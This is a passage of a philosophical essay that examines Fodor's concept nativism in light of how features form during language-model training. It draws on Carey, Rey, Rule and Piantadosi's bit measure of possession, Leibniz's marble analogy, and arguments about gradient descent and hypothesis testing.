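| "man", alone or within a word | 52% | 1% | 46% |
| Plural nouns for people | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Prepositions | 0% | 1% | 99% |

In general, detectors for particular tokens became less important during training, and features for grammatical categories became more important. Some latents mattered at only one checkpoint, and new ones became important even after accuracy had leveled off. In the multilingual model BLOOM, features shared by several languages replaced features specific to a single language.

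How strongly a feature is present can be a poor guide to whether the model uses it. Bayazit and colleagues compared Pythia-1B after 128 million and 1 billion tokens on sentences such as "The granddaughters of every customer don't". They removed the most important latents one at a time and measured how much the model's preference changed at each checkpoint. The relative size of these changes correlated at 0.32 with the relative length of a latent's vectors and at 0.93 with the estimated effects. Vector length did better in most of the other comparisons.

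The earliest checkpoint in these comparisons is at 128 million tokens, or about step 64. At that point, Pythia-1B chose the correct verb only about half the time, which is chance, so it is very unlikely to have used features for grammatical number to make verbs agree before training. By 4 billion tokens, its accuracy was above 90 percent.

The features that support a skill can also replace one another. Ge and colleagues studied how Pythia-160M handles sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", in which a phrase separates the subject from the verb. Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark the intervening phrase and its end. Three of the later features were each the most important contributor at different points in training. At each checkpoint, removing a few dozen features was enough to disrupt the model's performance.

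How soon a model's output reflects the information in its activations also depends on the training settings. He and colleagues trained three small models that differed only in the learning rate of the output layer. Each fourfold increase in that rate halved the number of steps before the median output-layer feature peaked, from 128 to 64 to 32. The models with higher rates also started expressing what probes could already read from their activations earlier in training, but all three finished with nearly the same loss.

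## Is having a concept available the same as possessing it?

In the language models that researchers have followed from step 0, the clearest early features are tied to single tokens, and most others form during training. A concept nativist can accept this, because on Jerry Fodor's view an innate concept has to be available at birth but doesn't have to be active. Every direction in an untrained network is available, so the argument from directions depends on whether having a concept available is enough to possess it.

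### Potential availability and triggering

Fodor made his most influential case for radical nativism in *The present status of the innateness controversy* (1981). He argued that empiricists and nativists must both accept some primitive concepts that nobody learns. Classical empiricists hold that these are sensory concepts such as RED, and that people build all other concepts from them. Fodor thought that attempts to break everyday concepts down into simpler ones had failed, so he concluded that nearly all of them are unlearned too.

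Fodor meant that babies have the potential to acquire the concept CARBURETOR, not that they already think about carburetors. Rule and Piantadosi quote a passage in which he describes the empiricist's primitives as "potentially available". An organism's biology determines which of these concepts it could come to have and which stimulations would make them available. Such a stimulation triggers the concept. For example, a child might acquire RED on first seeing something red. Because a trigger does not serve as evidence, it need not be related to the concept, and in principle seeing a swan for the first time could trigger SATURN.

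Few people have found this believable for most words, and Fodor himself ended the 1981 essay by writing, "I am not convinced myself." Laurence and Margolis (2015), in *Concept Nativism and Neural Plasticity*, defend a moderate nativism but call triggering "singularly implausible" as an account of how concepts like QUARK could lie unused for most of human history and then suddenly become active. Sterelny, in *Fodor's nativism*, agrees with Fodor that people don't usually acquire concepts by confirming definitions, but points out that the experience behind most concepts is not arbitrary and that the mind has to process it. Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini still defended triggering in *Fodor and the Innateness of All Basic Concepts* (2017). According to Rule and Piantadosi, part of his evidence is how quickly children acquire words.

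Gradient descent does not look much like triggering either, though this comparison is an inference, not a published argument. In the linear networks that Saxe and colleagues solved, correlations in the data determine which patterns the hidden layer comes to represent. What the network learns therefore matches the content of the data, and it would not have to if the data were only a trigger.

A defender of Fodor could reply that a weight update is just arithmetic and no more rational than a bump on the head. The psychologist Susan Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, defines learning more broadly. She counts a change in representations as learning if it responds to inputs that a scientist can recognize as relevant evidence, even if the learner never weighs that evidence. Gradient descent meets her definition. Even if it were not learning, the nativist would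 still need to show that the network contained something specific for training to trigger.

Fodor's treatment of complex concepts also counts against equating availability with possession. In 1981 he suggested that a complex concept such as GREEN OR SQUARE might at first be available only as a hypothesis, and that reasoning, memory and perception could use the concept only after the learner had confirmed the hypothesis. He was willing to call this genuine learning. So he allowed that, at least for complex concepts, a concept could be available to a learning process without the learner fully having it.

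### Rey's distinction and Carey's reply

In her 2009 book *The Origin of Concepts*, Carey argued that children create new primitive concepts. Her main example is whole numbers. Children first learn "one, two, three" as a list of meaningless words. They then match the first few words to their representations of small sets and generalize the pattern to the rest of the list. Carey called this process bootstrapping and held that it increases the child's expressive power.

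In *Innate and Learned*, the philosopher Georges Rey (2014) replied that evidence about which concepts children show at which age has no bearing on expressive power. In defending Fodor, he distinguishes possessing a concept from manifesting it. As Carey reports the distinction, a person manifests a concept if she can use it now in thought, inference and action, and possesses it if it has the potential to become manifest. Bootstrapping may explain how number concepts become manifest, but on Rey's view the child possessed them all along.

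Rey's main argument is about how a learner chooses among hypotheses, since any finite set of observations fits infinitely many of them. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this with the invented word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to everything else if it is blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the evidence alone cannot explain why people expect emeralds examined later to be green. Likewise, a child who has matched three number words to sets could continue the pattern in countless ways. Rey argues that she cannot select the right one unless her mind can already express it.

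He ends by proposing, as a compromise, that concepts can be both innate and learned. Learning can increase a child's "functioning psychological expressive power", meaning the concepts she can actually think with. Fodor was concerned with "semantic expressive power", meaning everything her innate resources could in principle express, and learning does not change that.

Carey replied that possession in Rey's sense is "unproblematic, but empty". If possessing a concept only means that some process of development could lead to it, then everyone possesses at birth every concept they will ever use. No empiricist has denied that, because whatever happens must have been possible. Carey also accused Rey of moving from this harmless claim to the much stronger one that these concepts already exist in the infant as a set of alternatives to select from.

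Carey illustrates the difference with the indigo bunting, a migratory bird that navigates by the stars. The part of the sky that marks north shifts over tens of thousands of years, so the birds could not rely on an inborn picture of the North Star. A nestling watches the sky turn, finds the center of rotation and stores the pattern of stars around it. When researchers made a planetarium sky rotate around an arbitrary point, the birds later treated that point as north. A nestling could therefore acquire any of a vast number of representations of north, but Carey sees no reason to think that any of them, including the correct one, is already in its head. The bird calculates one answer from what it sees rather than comparing candidates.

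Rule and Piantadosi find the example less clear, because the bird may already have something like a concept of the north star and only need to learn where the star is. But they agree with Carey about bare potential. They apply the philosopher David Chalmers's test for merely verbal disputes, which is to ban the disputed words and see whether any disagreement remains. Without "innate" and "possess", Rey's claim becomes that children could develop the concepts they later develop, which nobody disputes.

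Carey's reply works against the idea that merely being able to acquire a concept counts as possessing it, but Rey has a stronger case for some concepts than for others. Someone who already uses GREEN, SQUARE and OR has in her present mind the parts of GREEN OR SQUARE and a way to combine them, even if she has never thought of the combination. Carey accepts that this kind of expressive power is real, and says she would withdraw her claim about numbers if infants turned out to have innate resources that could express arithmetic. She insists only that researchers establish what those resources are.

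### Every concept along every direction

Neither side of this exchange discussed artificial networks, so applying their arguments to such networks is an inference. In Rey's terms, an untrained network possesses a feature if some later setting of its weights would make it represent that feature along one of its directions.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two units without a ReLU. If the subject of a sentence is plural, the first input is 1 and the second is 0. If it is singular, the values are swapped. The layer's activation along the direction (1, 0) is the activation of its first unit. If that unit's weights are (1, −1), this value is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones. If the weights are (−1, 1), the signs are reversed. If they are (0, 0), the value is always 0 and gives no information about the subject.

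Both codings are available before training. If availability were enough for possession, the network would already possess both, even though it can never use both at once. The two codings are compatible as possibilities, just as a coin can land either heads or tails, and they conflict only in actual use.

Features also can't be ranked by availability. "Plural", "written in Arabic script" and "plural on even-numbered pages and singular on odd-numbered ones" are all equally available along a given direction, as long as some setting of the earlier weights would make each of them readable there. If availability were enough for possession, an untrained network would possess all three equally, along every direction.

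Some nativists might accept this conclusion because they already think part of their view is trivial. According to the blog post *Nativism, Rationalism and Empiricism-1* (2014), both Fodor and Noam Chomsky regarded the claim that the mind has innate structure as close to a tautology. A nativist who agrees with them can say that the network possessed its features before training. But this would then give the nativist no predictions about the network that an empiricist wouldn't also make.

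Rey's own argument gives nativists a reason to want more than availability. If the data fit both a sensible hypothesis and a grue-like one, something other than the data has to favor the sensible one. Availability can't do this if every coding in the space is equally available. The argument therefore supports the claim that the learner has a bias, which might come from its architecture, initial weights or learning rule.

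Moderate nativists also claim more than availability. Laurence and Margolis point out that everyone accepts some innate structure, since a blank mind could not learn. They see the dispute as being about how much of that structure is specialized. Nativists expect many innate concepts or special-purpose learning systems, for example for faces, food or number, while empiricists expect mostly a few general-purpose systems. By this standard, a randomly initialized network that uses one learning rule for everything is close to a textbook empiricist learner. One of the empiricist theories they cite, by Timothy Rogers and James McClelland, is built around a general-purpose network much like the one Rogers described at the 2005 symposium.

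Elliott Sober's suggested definition of innateness, which Gross and Rey discuss in *Innateness*, does not help the argument from directions either. On this definition, a trait is innate if it emerges in all of a range of environments. For a network, the environments would be training sets. Directions pass this test, but only because they never change. A feature for commas might also pass, since almost any English text would teach a network to detect them. Gross and Rey illustrate the same problem with the belief that one has a nose, which nearly everyone acquires but presumably has to learn.

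A nativist could instead question the evidence that a network lacks a concept. Fodor (2004) criticized the common assumption that a creature has a concept if it can distinguish the things the concept applies to from other things. In his view, having a concept means being able to think about something as such. A probe tests roughly for the ability to distinguish, so a failed probe would not show that the network lacks the concept in his sense. But a direction alone does not enable a network to think about anything, so it would not be enough for having a concept either.

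### Leibniz's two blocks of marble

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz drew the relevant distinction about three centuries ago, in reply to John Locke's claim that the mind begins as an empty page. In *New Essays on Human Understanding* (modern English version by Jonathan Bennett, 2005), Leibniz compares the mind to a block of marble. A sculptor can carve Hercules from a uniform block, but it is "entirely neutral as to whether it takes Hercules' shape or some other". Another block might have veins that already mark out Hercules. The sculptor would still have to work hard to expose and polish them, but Hercules would be "in a way innate" in the stone.

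Leibniz says that ideas are innate only in the way that Hercules is in a block of marble whose veins already mark out his shape. He requires "a disposition, an aptitude, a preformation", and not just a "bare faculty", the mere possibility of understanding something, which he compares to the power of wax to take any shape. He also holds that people can learn things that are innate, so he would not have seen the length of training as an objection.

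Leibniz's main reason for believing in veins does not apply to neural networks. He thought experience could never show that a truth of arithmetic or geometry is necessary, so the mind had to be the source of that knowledge. When his opponent objects that every knowable truth would then be innate, he accepts this for necessary truths but not for facts learned through the senses. Even so, his distinction between the shapes a block of stone could take and the veins in it before carving applies to any system that can take many forms.

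The activation space of an untrained network resembles the uniform block. If a layer's weights are independent, normally distributed numbers with the same variance, the random draw favors no direction. Any particular random network is less uniform, because its weights have specific values that make it respond more strongly to some inputs than to others. Leibniz would have expected this, since he thought that no real surface is perfectly homogeneous. But this accidental grain doesn't outline the features a network will learn in the way that a vein could outline Hercules. A wide random layer makes hundreds of thousands of pairwise ANDs readable without marking out the few that a task will need. In the networks of Lecomte and colleagues, the initial weights influenced where a feature ended up but not which features the networks learned.

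Architecture is a better candidate for a built-in disposition toward certain features. Suppose we rearrange the pixels of every image in a collection in the same way. A fully connected layer, in which every unit receives every pixel, learns equally well on average from the rearranged images if it starts with independent random weights, because nothing in it depends on which pixels are neighbors. A convolutional layer does depend on this, since each of its units receives only a small patch. It loses the edges and textures it would normally detect, so it has a disposition toward ordinary images that the fully connected layer lacks. However, this disposition favors a broad class of local patterns, not a dog's snout in particular.

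Initial features can also be biased toward a task. For example, single-token features exist at step 0 because the designers of a language model give each token its own vector. But nothing comparable singles out a particular sense of a word such as "firm".

A vein reduces how much a network still has to learn, whether by a little or a lot. The clearest veins are in networks already trained on something else. In the experiment by Dominé and colleagues, for example, a hidden layer that had learned a hierarchy of living things helped the network extend a new property to related items.

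### Measuring possession in bits

Rule and Piantadosi think that possession itself comes in degrees. They let T(c) be the total information needed to specify a concept c, for example the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. R(c) is the number of bits that a learner still has to take from outside in order to select c and represent it. Then

degree of possession of c = T(c) − R(c)

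They illustrate this with word processors that can all produce the text of *The Hobbit*. The book has about 489,000 characters, which they estimate take only about 587,000 bits to specify because English is partly predictable. An ordinary word processor contains almost none of this information, so the user has to supply it by typing. Other versions have extra, unlabeled buttons that insert stored text, and the user only has to press them in the right order.

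| Program | Bits the user must supply | Bits possessed |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard only | 587,000 | about 0 |
| One button for each of 4,850 sentences | 36,316 | 550,684 (94%) |
| One button for each of 19 chapters | 57 | 586,943 (over 99.9%) |
| One button for the whole book | almost none | almost all |

The number of bits for the chapters is the base-2 logarithm of 19!, the number of possible orders. For the sentences, Rule and Piantadosi seem to have used the natural logarithm of 4,850! by mistake. The base-2 logarithm is about 52,400, so the program possesses about 91 percent of the book instead of 94 percent, which doesn't change the point of the example.

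All four programs can produce the same texts, because each has a keyboard. In Rey's terms, they have equal semantic expressive power, but they differ greatly in how much of *The Hobbit* they contain. Rule and Piantadosi make the same point with avocados. If you have ten after picking four, you must have started with six. If being able to pick an avocado counted as having it, you would have had ten all along, because you could always have picked more.

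Rule and Piantadosi's measure also connects possession to learning. If a learner gives a hypothesis a probability of 1 in 1,024, selecting it takes ten bits. If evidence raises the probability to 1 in 2, selecting it takes one bit. The learner then possesses the concept to a greater degree, even though the set of possible hypotheses has not changed. Fodor would have called this a change in belief about a concept the learner already had, but Rule and Piantadosi count it as partly acquiring the concept.

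By this measure, R(c) would be small compared with T(c) in triggering, because a brief experience would release a large amount of stored information. The bunting may be a real example. Its navigation system already has a use for a representation of north and needs only its location. Specifying a point in the sky to within 5 degrees takes about nine bits, although storing the surrounding pattern of stars would take more.

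### The bits that pick out a direction

The following calculation, which is not in the published literature on nativism, shows why the measure doesn't give the nativist a successful new argument. The argument would be that if the directions already exist and training only has to choose among them, R(c) may be small for every feature.

By the earlier formula, a space of d dimensions contains at least exp(dε²/4) nearly orthogonal directions. Picking one item from a list of N takes log₂ N bits, so picking one of these directions takes

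dε² / (4 ln 2) bits

For d = 4,096, this is about 15 bits at a tolerance of 0.1 and 59 bits at a tolerance of 0.2. Both numbers look tiny next to the 587,000 bits of *The Hobbit*, as though the network already possessed nearly everything.

But these bits only identify a direction. In the sentence program, pressing a button produces a sentence because the program has stored that sentence. A direction in an untrained network is like a button with no sentence stored for it. The same 15 bits identify the direction whether it will later represent plurality, Arabic script or nothing. In the two-unit example, the direction was (1, 0) in all three cases, and only the weights (1, −1), (−1, 1) or (0, 0) determined what the reading meant. The increase from 15 to 59 bits comes from a looser tolerance, which makes the list of directions longer without adding content to any of them.

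The list also leaves out almost every direction. Specifying an arbitrary direction in d dimensions to within an angle θ takes about d log₂(1/sin θ) bits. In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.6 with the intended direction takes about 1,300 bits, and a cosine of 0.9 takes about 4,900. The extra bits only make the direction's coordinates more exact. As with the word embeddings, a rotation can change every direction's coordinates without changing what the network does.

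A random layer with 1,000 inputs has 499,500 pairs of inputs, so naming the AND of one pair takes about 19 bits, not many more than naming a direction. But unlike a direction with no particular weights behind it, that AND is content the network carries before training, because the random weights already make it readable.

A nativist could still reply that a direction has no parts that are themselves features, so perhaps it is primitive in Fodor's sense and therefore unlearned. But *Are most of our concepts innate?* argues that a concept can be primitive at one level of explanation and still be partly acquired, if the lower-level conditions responsible for it are acquired. In a network, the weights that make a direction carry a feature would be such conditions.

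### Objections to the measure

Rey could object that Rule and Piantadosi address a different question. T(c) − R(c) tracks something like functioning expressive power, which he already agrees learning can increase. The measure therefore does not refute his claim about semantic expressive power, but it offers a way to quantify the differences between learners that his sense of possession leaves out.

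Another difficulty is that T(c) depends on the language used to describe the concept. Rule and Piantadosi note that changing the language changes T(c) by at most a constant. But the constant is the same for every concept, so while it hardly matters for one with a long description, such as *The Hobbit*, it could be larger than the whole description of a simple one, such as RED.

The measure can also give odd results from one moment to the next. Rule and Piantadosi say that a mind currently representing CARBURETOR needs no more information, so it fully possesses the concept at that moment. By the same reasoning, a word processor fully possesses *The Hobbit* once somebody has typed it in, and loses nearly all of that possession when she closes the file without saving. The measure seems to reflect what a system is currently doing more than what it has. One could measure R(c) only when the concept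 is not in use, but that would be a different definition.

A small R(c) also doesn't explain where the stored information came from. R(c) would be the same whether evolution, a designer or earlier learning supplied it. Rule and Piantadosi admit that a learner might also extract the remaining bits by a process like triggering, but they reply that Bayesian models already explain how a learner can rationally get them from evidence. This makes learning a good explanation, but it doesn't rule out triggering in every case.

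The result also depends on what counts as outside. Rule and Piantadosi include any source beyond the mechanism that selects concepts, even the learner's own memory. For the AND in a random layer, this choice changes the number of bits needed by a factor of several hundred. A selector with access to the layer's weights needs a short recipe and the 19 bits that identify the pair. Without that access, it needs one bit per unit to specify whether the readout adds or subtracts that unit, which comes to 10,000 bits for a layer of 10,000 units. Gradient descent falls somewhere in between, because it isn't given the pair but calculates each update from the activations that the random weights produce.

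## Does a fixed space of possible weights support the nativist?

A nativist who gives up the argument from directions has a stronger one. A network's architecture (its layers, its units and the connections between them) determines the set of functions it can compute as its weights vary. Training changes the weights but not the architecture, so it can only move the network from one function in this set to another. If so, the trained network's features were available before training as complete computations, not just as empty directions.

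Rule and Piantadosi state this argument for deep networks when they explain Fodor's reasoning. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) raise the same worry about machine learning in general: if all learning from examples needs a space of hypotheses, the learner must start with every concept it will ever learn.

### What the architecture determines

The network y = abx has one input, x, and two weights, a and b. The set of functions it can compute contains every function of the form y = cx and no others. The set therefore includes y = 4x before training, and no amount of training will add y = x².

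Larger networks have limits too. For example, a network without a hidden layer cannot learn XOR (whether exactly one of two inputs is present) from any data until someone adds a layer. Fodor's claim that learning cannot increase expressive power is true of a network with a fixed architecture.

But we can learn very little from the set about what a particular network represents. If both weights start at 0.01, the network computes y = 0.0001x. Its set includes both y = 4x and y = −4x, and would be the same if both weights were zero. A network with 160 million weights, each stored in 16 bits, has 2 to the power of 2.56 billion possible settings. Some of them make the network assign "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Swapping the output weights for the two words in any of these gives another possible setting, which makes "is" more probable.

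Two networks with the same architecture have the same set of possible weights, even if one writes fluent English and the other produces noise. The set therefore describes what the architecture can express. What a network represents at initialization depends on its actual weights at that point.

### Universal systems and limited ones

Rule and Piantadosi accept that learning does not increase a mind's theoretical expressive power, but they think Fodor drew the wrong conclusion from this. A Turing-universal system can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. Even very simple systems can be Turing-universal. Rule 110, for example, is a row of black and white cells with eight rules that determine each cell's next color from its current color and those of its two neighbors.

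Rule and Piantadosi argue that people are universal in this sense too. Alan Turing modeled his abstract machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper, and people can learn universal programming languages and reason about what programs will do. If concepts are computations, a universal mind can already express every possible concept, so learning one cannot make new thoughts possible. Fodor, by contrast, holds that acquiring the primitive concept FOX makes thoughts about foxes possible for the first time. Rule and Piantadosi think learning a concept makes the right computation easier to select, which they measure in bits.

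Fodor could reply that they have conceded his main point, since learning can't add expressive power if there is none left to gain. But their argument also implies that expressive power is a poor reason to credit anyone with a concept. The cellular automaton Rule 110 can express whatever computation CARBURETOR turns out to be, yet nobody thinks a row of colored cells has the concept of a carburetor.

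A network of fixed size that runs for a fixed number of steps is not universal, so Rule and Piantadosi's other argument, about minds with limited resources, fits it better. Suppose a mind can combine at most five symbols at once, so it cannot express a concept that takes six primitives. If it groups the primitives into two chunks of three and gives each chunk its own symbol, it can express the concept with two symbols. Five such chunks would let it combine fifteen primitives. Fodor accepted that a change in such limits could let a mind express new concepts, but he doubted that learning would cause the change. He also framed his argument around minds with unlimited resources. Rule and Piantadosi reply that real people's resources are always limited, and they cite computer models that infer useful chunks from evidence.

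A nativist could object that the ability to form chunks was there from the start, so everything the mind could reach by forming chunks was also settled in advance. That is true of what the mind could eventually express, but before it formed the chunks, it could not have stated a hypothesis that used the new concept.

Something similar can happen between the layers of a network, though this comparison is an inference, not one Rule and Piantadosi make. Suppose a network has two inputs, b₁ and b₂, each 0 or 1, and a hidden layer of three ReLU units. The first two units copy the inputs. The third starts with weights (1, 0), so it also copies b₁, and no weighted sum of the three units equals the XOR of the inputs. Training then changes the third unit's weights to (1, 1) and its bias to −1, so it computes b₁ AND b₂. The next layer can now express XOR as b₁ + b₂ − 2(b₁ AND b₂). The network's expressive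 power is unchanged, since it could always have had these weights, but the next layer can now compute a function of its inputs that no choice of its own weights allowed before.

Turing considered the general puzzle in 1950, as Rule and Piantadosi recount. He noted that a learning machine might seem paradoxical, because its rules should describe how it will react whatever happens to it. "How can the rules of operation of the machine change?" he asked. He answered that the rules that change in learning are "of a rather less pretentious kind, claiming only an ephemeral validity". In a neural network, the permanent rules would be the arithmetic of the layers and the procedure for updating the weights, and the ephemeral rules would be the weights. Someone who knew all the permanent rules would still need the data to work out what the weights will become.

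### Does gradient descent test hypotheses?

Fodor's later versions of the circularity argument no longer depended on which concepts are primitive. At the Cognitive Science Society's 2005 symposium, he used BACHELOR as an example. To learn that it applies to unmarried men, a person has to think about the property of being an unmarried man. In Fodor's view, anyone who can do that already has the concept, whether or not the concept has a definition. By 2008 he had concluded that nobody can learn any concept, simple or complex.

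This argument would apply to a network only if training tested settings of the weights and the network represented each setting before testing it. Gradient descent instead uses the slope of the error at the current setting to choose the next one. In the earlier example with a single weight, it moved the weight from 0.1 to 0.26 using the slope at 0.1, without trying 0.2 or 0.5 and comparing the results. A run of 143,000 steps, the length of Pythia's training, visits at most 143,001 settings, including the first, and nothing in the network or the training program represents the others.

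The network uses its current weights to make a prediction, but it does not represent them as the right ones, so it does not represent them as a hypothesis either.

A defender of Fodor could define "hypothesis testing" more loosely, as any change guided by errors, so that gradient descent qualifies. But this definition no longer requires the learner to think of a hypothesis before confirming it, and the circularity came from that requirement.

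Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, argue that even explicit hypothesis testing need not be circular. They imagine a dancer who has missed a class and tries to work out an eight-move sequence by watching the others. She corrects her mental description after each viewing, until she realizes she has left out just one move. She then knows what the complete description must be, although she has not yet put it together. Her evidence for the new complex concept therefore comes before the concept itself. Gradient descent follows a similar order, since it uses the errors made with the old weights to compute the new ones.

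If the dancer were less confident, she might complete the description and then watch again to check it. Margolis and Laurence think this could count as learning too, because learning can be an extended event in which someone acquires a concept partway through and confirms it later.

### Finding a hypothesis by luck

In *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, the philosopher Michael Deigan (2021) accepts, for the sake of argument, Fodor's claims that learning a concept requires testing hypotheses and that anyone able to think of something as a C has the concept C. But he denies that someone who thinks of a hypothesis once must have the ability to think of it.

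His example is a student who draws number 58 at random from a bag of 10,000 numbered balls. She had no ability to draw that ball, and if she tried again she would almost certainly fail. In the same way, a learner might reach a hypothesis by chance without having had the ability to think it, and so without already having the concepts in it.

Deigan applies this to a computer model of how children learn about magnets, by Ullman, Goodman and Tenenbaum. The model holds one theory at a time and replaces a random part of it with something randomly generated. It keeps the new theory if that theory makes the observations more likely, and occasionally even if it doesn't. Suppose a child has divided objects into magnets and everything else. A random change might introduce a third class of objects, which magnets attract but which do not attract one another. If the observations support the new theory,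 later theories will start from it. The child can then think about magnetic objects reliably, an ability she gained because the evidence confirmed a lucky guess.

One objection is that a child could not sample from a space of theories without already representing every theory in it. Deigan answers that the child needs only a procedure for constructing the theories, just as a person can produce a new English sentence without having stored it. Ullman and colleagues conceded to Fodor that all the concepts must be accessible at the start, but Deigan thinks they conceded too much.

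This reply carries over well to networks, since a training program needs a rule for changing the weights but no list of the possible settings. The point about luck carries over less well, because Rule and Piantadosi note that Deigan's argument would not apply to a learner that selects its hypotheses deterministically. Training usually involves random initial weights and a random order of examples, but once these are set, each update follows deterministically from the last. The outcome also depends little on luck. Choshen and colleagues' four GPT-2 models started from different random seeds and came to make similar grammatical judgments.

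An untrained network may therefore be reliably able to become one that makes verbs agree with their subjects. That doesn't mean it can already do this, just as a newborn's ability to learn French doesn't mean it can already speak French.

### Learning without hypotheses

Margolis and Laurence also reject the premise that Deigan grants. Someone who has only ever seen white swans may acquire the concept BLACK SWAN by seeing one. A friend's description of a new pasta sauce may give you a concept of the whole recipe. A mind might also have a mechanism that detects when two properties keep occurring together and forms a concept of the combination. None of these processes requires the learner to make a guess and then check it. Their function is to extract information from the world, so they also differ from acquiring a concept through a pill or a blow to the head.

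On their account, people can learn primitive concepts in a similar way. A child who meets zebras records what they look like under a new mental symbol and assumes that they share some hidden nature that explains their appearance. If she finds out that one of the animals is really a horse, she stops applying the symbol to it. These two dispositions keep the symbol connected to zebras without defining it in terms of other concepts. If she had met giraffes instead, she would have acquired the concept GIRAFFE.

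Fodor replied that the child learns a *theory* about zebras, and that this causes her to acquire the concept without learning it. He argued that a bump on the head might give someone the same theory. Margolis and Laurence answer that a few flukes prove nothing about the normal case, just as the existence of penguins does not prove that birds cannot fly.

They give three typical marks of learning without defining it. The learner changes in response to the environment, the system that changes has the function of responding that way, and what the learner acquires is related in content to the experience. Gradient descent seems to have all three. It changes the weights in response to data, its designers built it to do so, and what the network learns can match patterns in the data, as in the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues.

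### New representations from old causes

In *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea thinks that most of Fodor's critics still assume a learner needs older representations to get a new one. Shea argues that a new representation can also develop from things that represent nothing, and that neural networks provide examples.

Fodor argued that neural networks offer nothing new on this question. Researchers who model the mind with networks often speak of distributed representations, each spread over many units, and Fodor asked what those units are. If they are neurons, the claim is only about the brain's hardware. If they are other representations, each standing for some small feature, then a distributed representation is a complex concept built from simpler ones. That would be the old empiricist program, which he thought had failed.

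Shea answers that the units can carry information without representing anything. One thing carries correlational information about another if its presence changes the other's probability. Such information is everywhere, including in the activations of a random network. Theories of representation differ on what more is needed, but on all of them correlation alone is not enough.

His first example is a network that classifies colors. Its input is twelve measurements of the light from a sample, each written as an eight-digit binary number, which makes 96 input units. A measurement of 211, for instance, becomes 11010011. Each digit makes sense only as part of the whole number, so even in the input layer it is hard to see what an individual unit would represent.

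His main example is NETtalk, a network from 1987 that learned to convert written English into speech sounds. Its training targets were individual sounds, but during training the activation vectors of its hidden layer formed two groups, one for vowels and one for consonants. These groups did not exist before training, although the activations already carried some information about the text. The input units represented letters, but "vowel" was never defined in terms of letters, either by the designers or within the network, so the inputs helped cause the new representation without supplying its meaning.

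Shea checks this against two theories of representation. On Fodor's own theory, a symbol represents whatever reliably causes it, provided other things cause it only because that link exists. On Shea's theory, a symbol represents the condition the system had to track for training to shape the system as it did. On both theories, the vowel and consonant representations are new.

Babies may do something similar with faces. Within half an hour of birth, they prefer to look at moving patterns of blobs arranged roughly like a face. Morton and Johnson theorize that this preference gives a second brain system the examples it needs to learn individual faces, such as John's. The baby neither infers John from blobs nor merely has a concept of him triggered. If it were mere triggering, it would be a coincidence that the baby needs to see *John* in order to recognize him.

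These conclusions depend on disputed theories of representation, and Shea notes that Fodor did not seem keen on his own theory. Superposition gives a separate reason to doubt that distributed features are built from the meanings of units. If a feature's direction runs across many polysemantic units, each of which responds to several unrelated things, it is hard to see how the units' meanings could combine to form the feature's meaning.

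Some features do consist of earlier ones. In the XOR example, the third unit ends up computing b₁ AND b₂, which we naturally describe in terms of the two inputs. But training changed the unit's weights from (1, 0) to (1, 1) by calculating slopes and errors, without reasoning from the meanings of b₁ and b₂. Shea's claim is about the process of training, not its result, so such examples do not count against it.

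### Fodor's attractors

In *LOT 2* (2008), Fodor tried to give experience a larger role while still denying that anyone learns concepts. He also wanted to avoid the view that concepts simply grow, as fingers do. He proposed that people first learn a stereotype, such as a statistical summary of what typical doorknobs are like, and that the brain then produces the concept from it by a process that is neither rational nor psychological. Rule and Piantadosi quote his description of this process as "a kind of thing that our sort of brain tissue just does".

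Fodor suggested that this second stage might involve a landscape of attractors. An attractor is a state that a system moves toward from any nearby state, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley. Learning a stereotype puts the mind somewhere in the landscape. If that place is close enough to an attractor, the mind moves to the attractor and acquires the concept. The initial arrangement of the attractors is innate.

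Margolis and Laurence find this account hard to reconcile with Fodor's other views. If learning requires testing hypotheses, and testing a hypothesis requires already having what one is trying to learn, then nobody can learn a stereotype either. If people learn stereotypes in some other way, perhaps they learn concepts in that way too. The account also doesn't easily explain why many people have nearly the same stereotype for gerbils and hamsters but a separate concept for each. Color concepts are another problem, because languages draw the boundaries between colors in different places, although the best examples of basic colors are much the same everywhere. If similar stereotypes fell into the same innate valleys, children around the world should end up with the same color concepts.

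Gradient descent can also be pictured as a descent into a valley. Its landscape is the loss surface, whose height at each setting of the weights is the network's error. But this surface depends on the data as well as the architecture. For the two-weight network y = abx with the target y = cx, and inputs whose average square is 1, the loss is

(c − ab)² / 2

The architecture determines that the lowest points satisfy an equation of the form ab = c, and the data determine c. Suppose training starts at a = 0.02 and b = 0.01. If c is 4, the weights end up near (2, 2), and if c is −4, they end up near (2, −2).

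Training therefore reverses Fodor's proposal, in which experience determines where the mind starts on a landscape that the brain provides. In training, the data help to shape the landscape, and the random initialization determines where the network starts. The starting point still affects where the weights end up. From (−0.02, −0.01), training on the first target leads to about (−2, −2), but these weights compute the same function as (2, 2).

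According to Rule and Piantadosi, Fodor left open the possibility that learning and maturation could rearrange the attractors over time. That would make his proposal more like training. But the more experience shapes the attractors, the less an innate landscape can explain which concepts people acquire.

Fodor may have had the brain's activity in mind rather than its connections, in which case activation space is a closer comparison than the space of weights. Shea mentions networks whose representations are attractors in activation space. Language models have something loosely similar in the plateaus that Janiak and colleagues found in trained models but not in randomly initialized ones. (A plateau is not an attractor, since nothing has to move toward its center.)

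### Which nativist claims survive

The claim that acquiring concepts requires prior structure is easy to defend. A network without a hidden layer cannot learn XOR, and no network learns without a rule for changing its weights. But this is architectural nativism, the view that the mind has innate mechanisms, which empiricists also accept. *No more Mad-dog Concept Nativism* (Japola-DesVergnes, 2013) distinguishes it from representational nativism, the view that the mind has innate contents such as concepts.

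She argues that Descartes and Fodor both concluded too quickly that ideas are innate because the ability to form them is. The argument from a fixed space of weights makes much the same inference, from the functions a network could compute to the functions it already has. Fodor recognized the difference in 1998, when he wrote that acquiring RED requires only an innate sensory system, which is not itself a concept.

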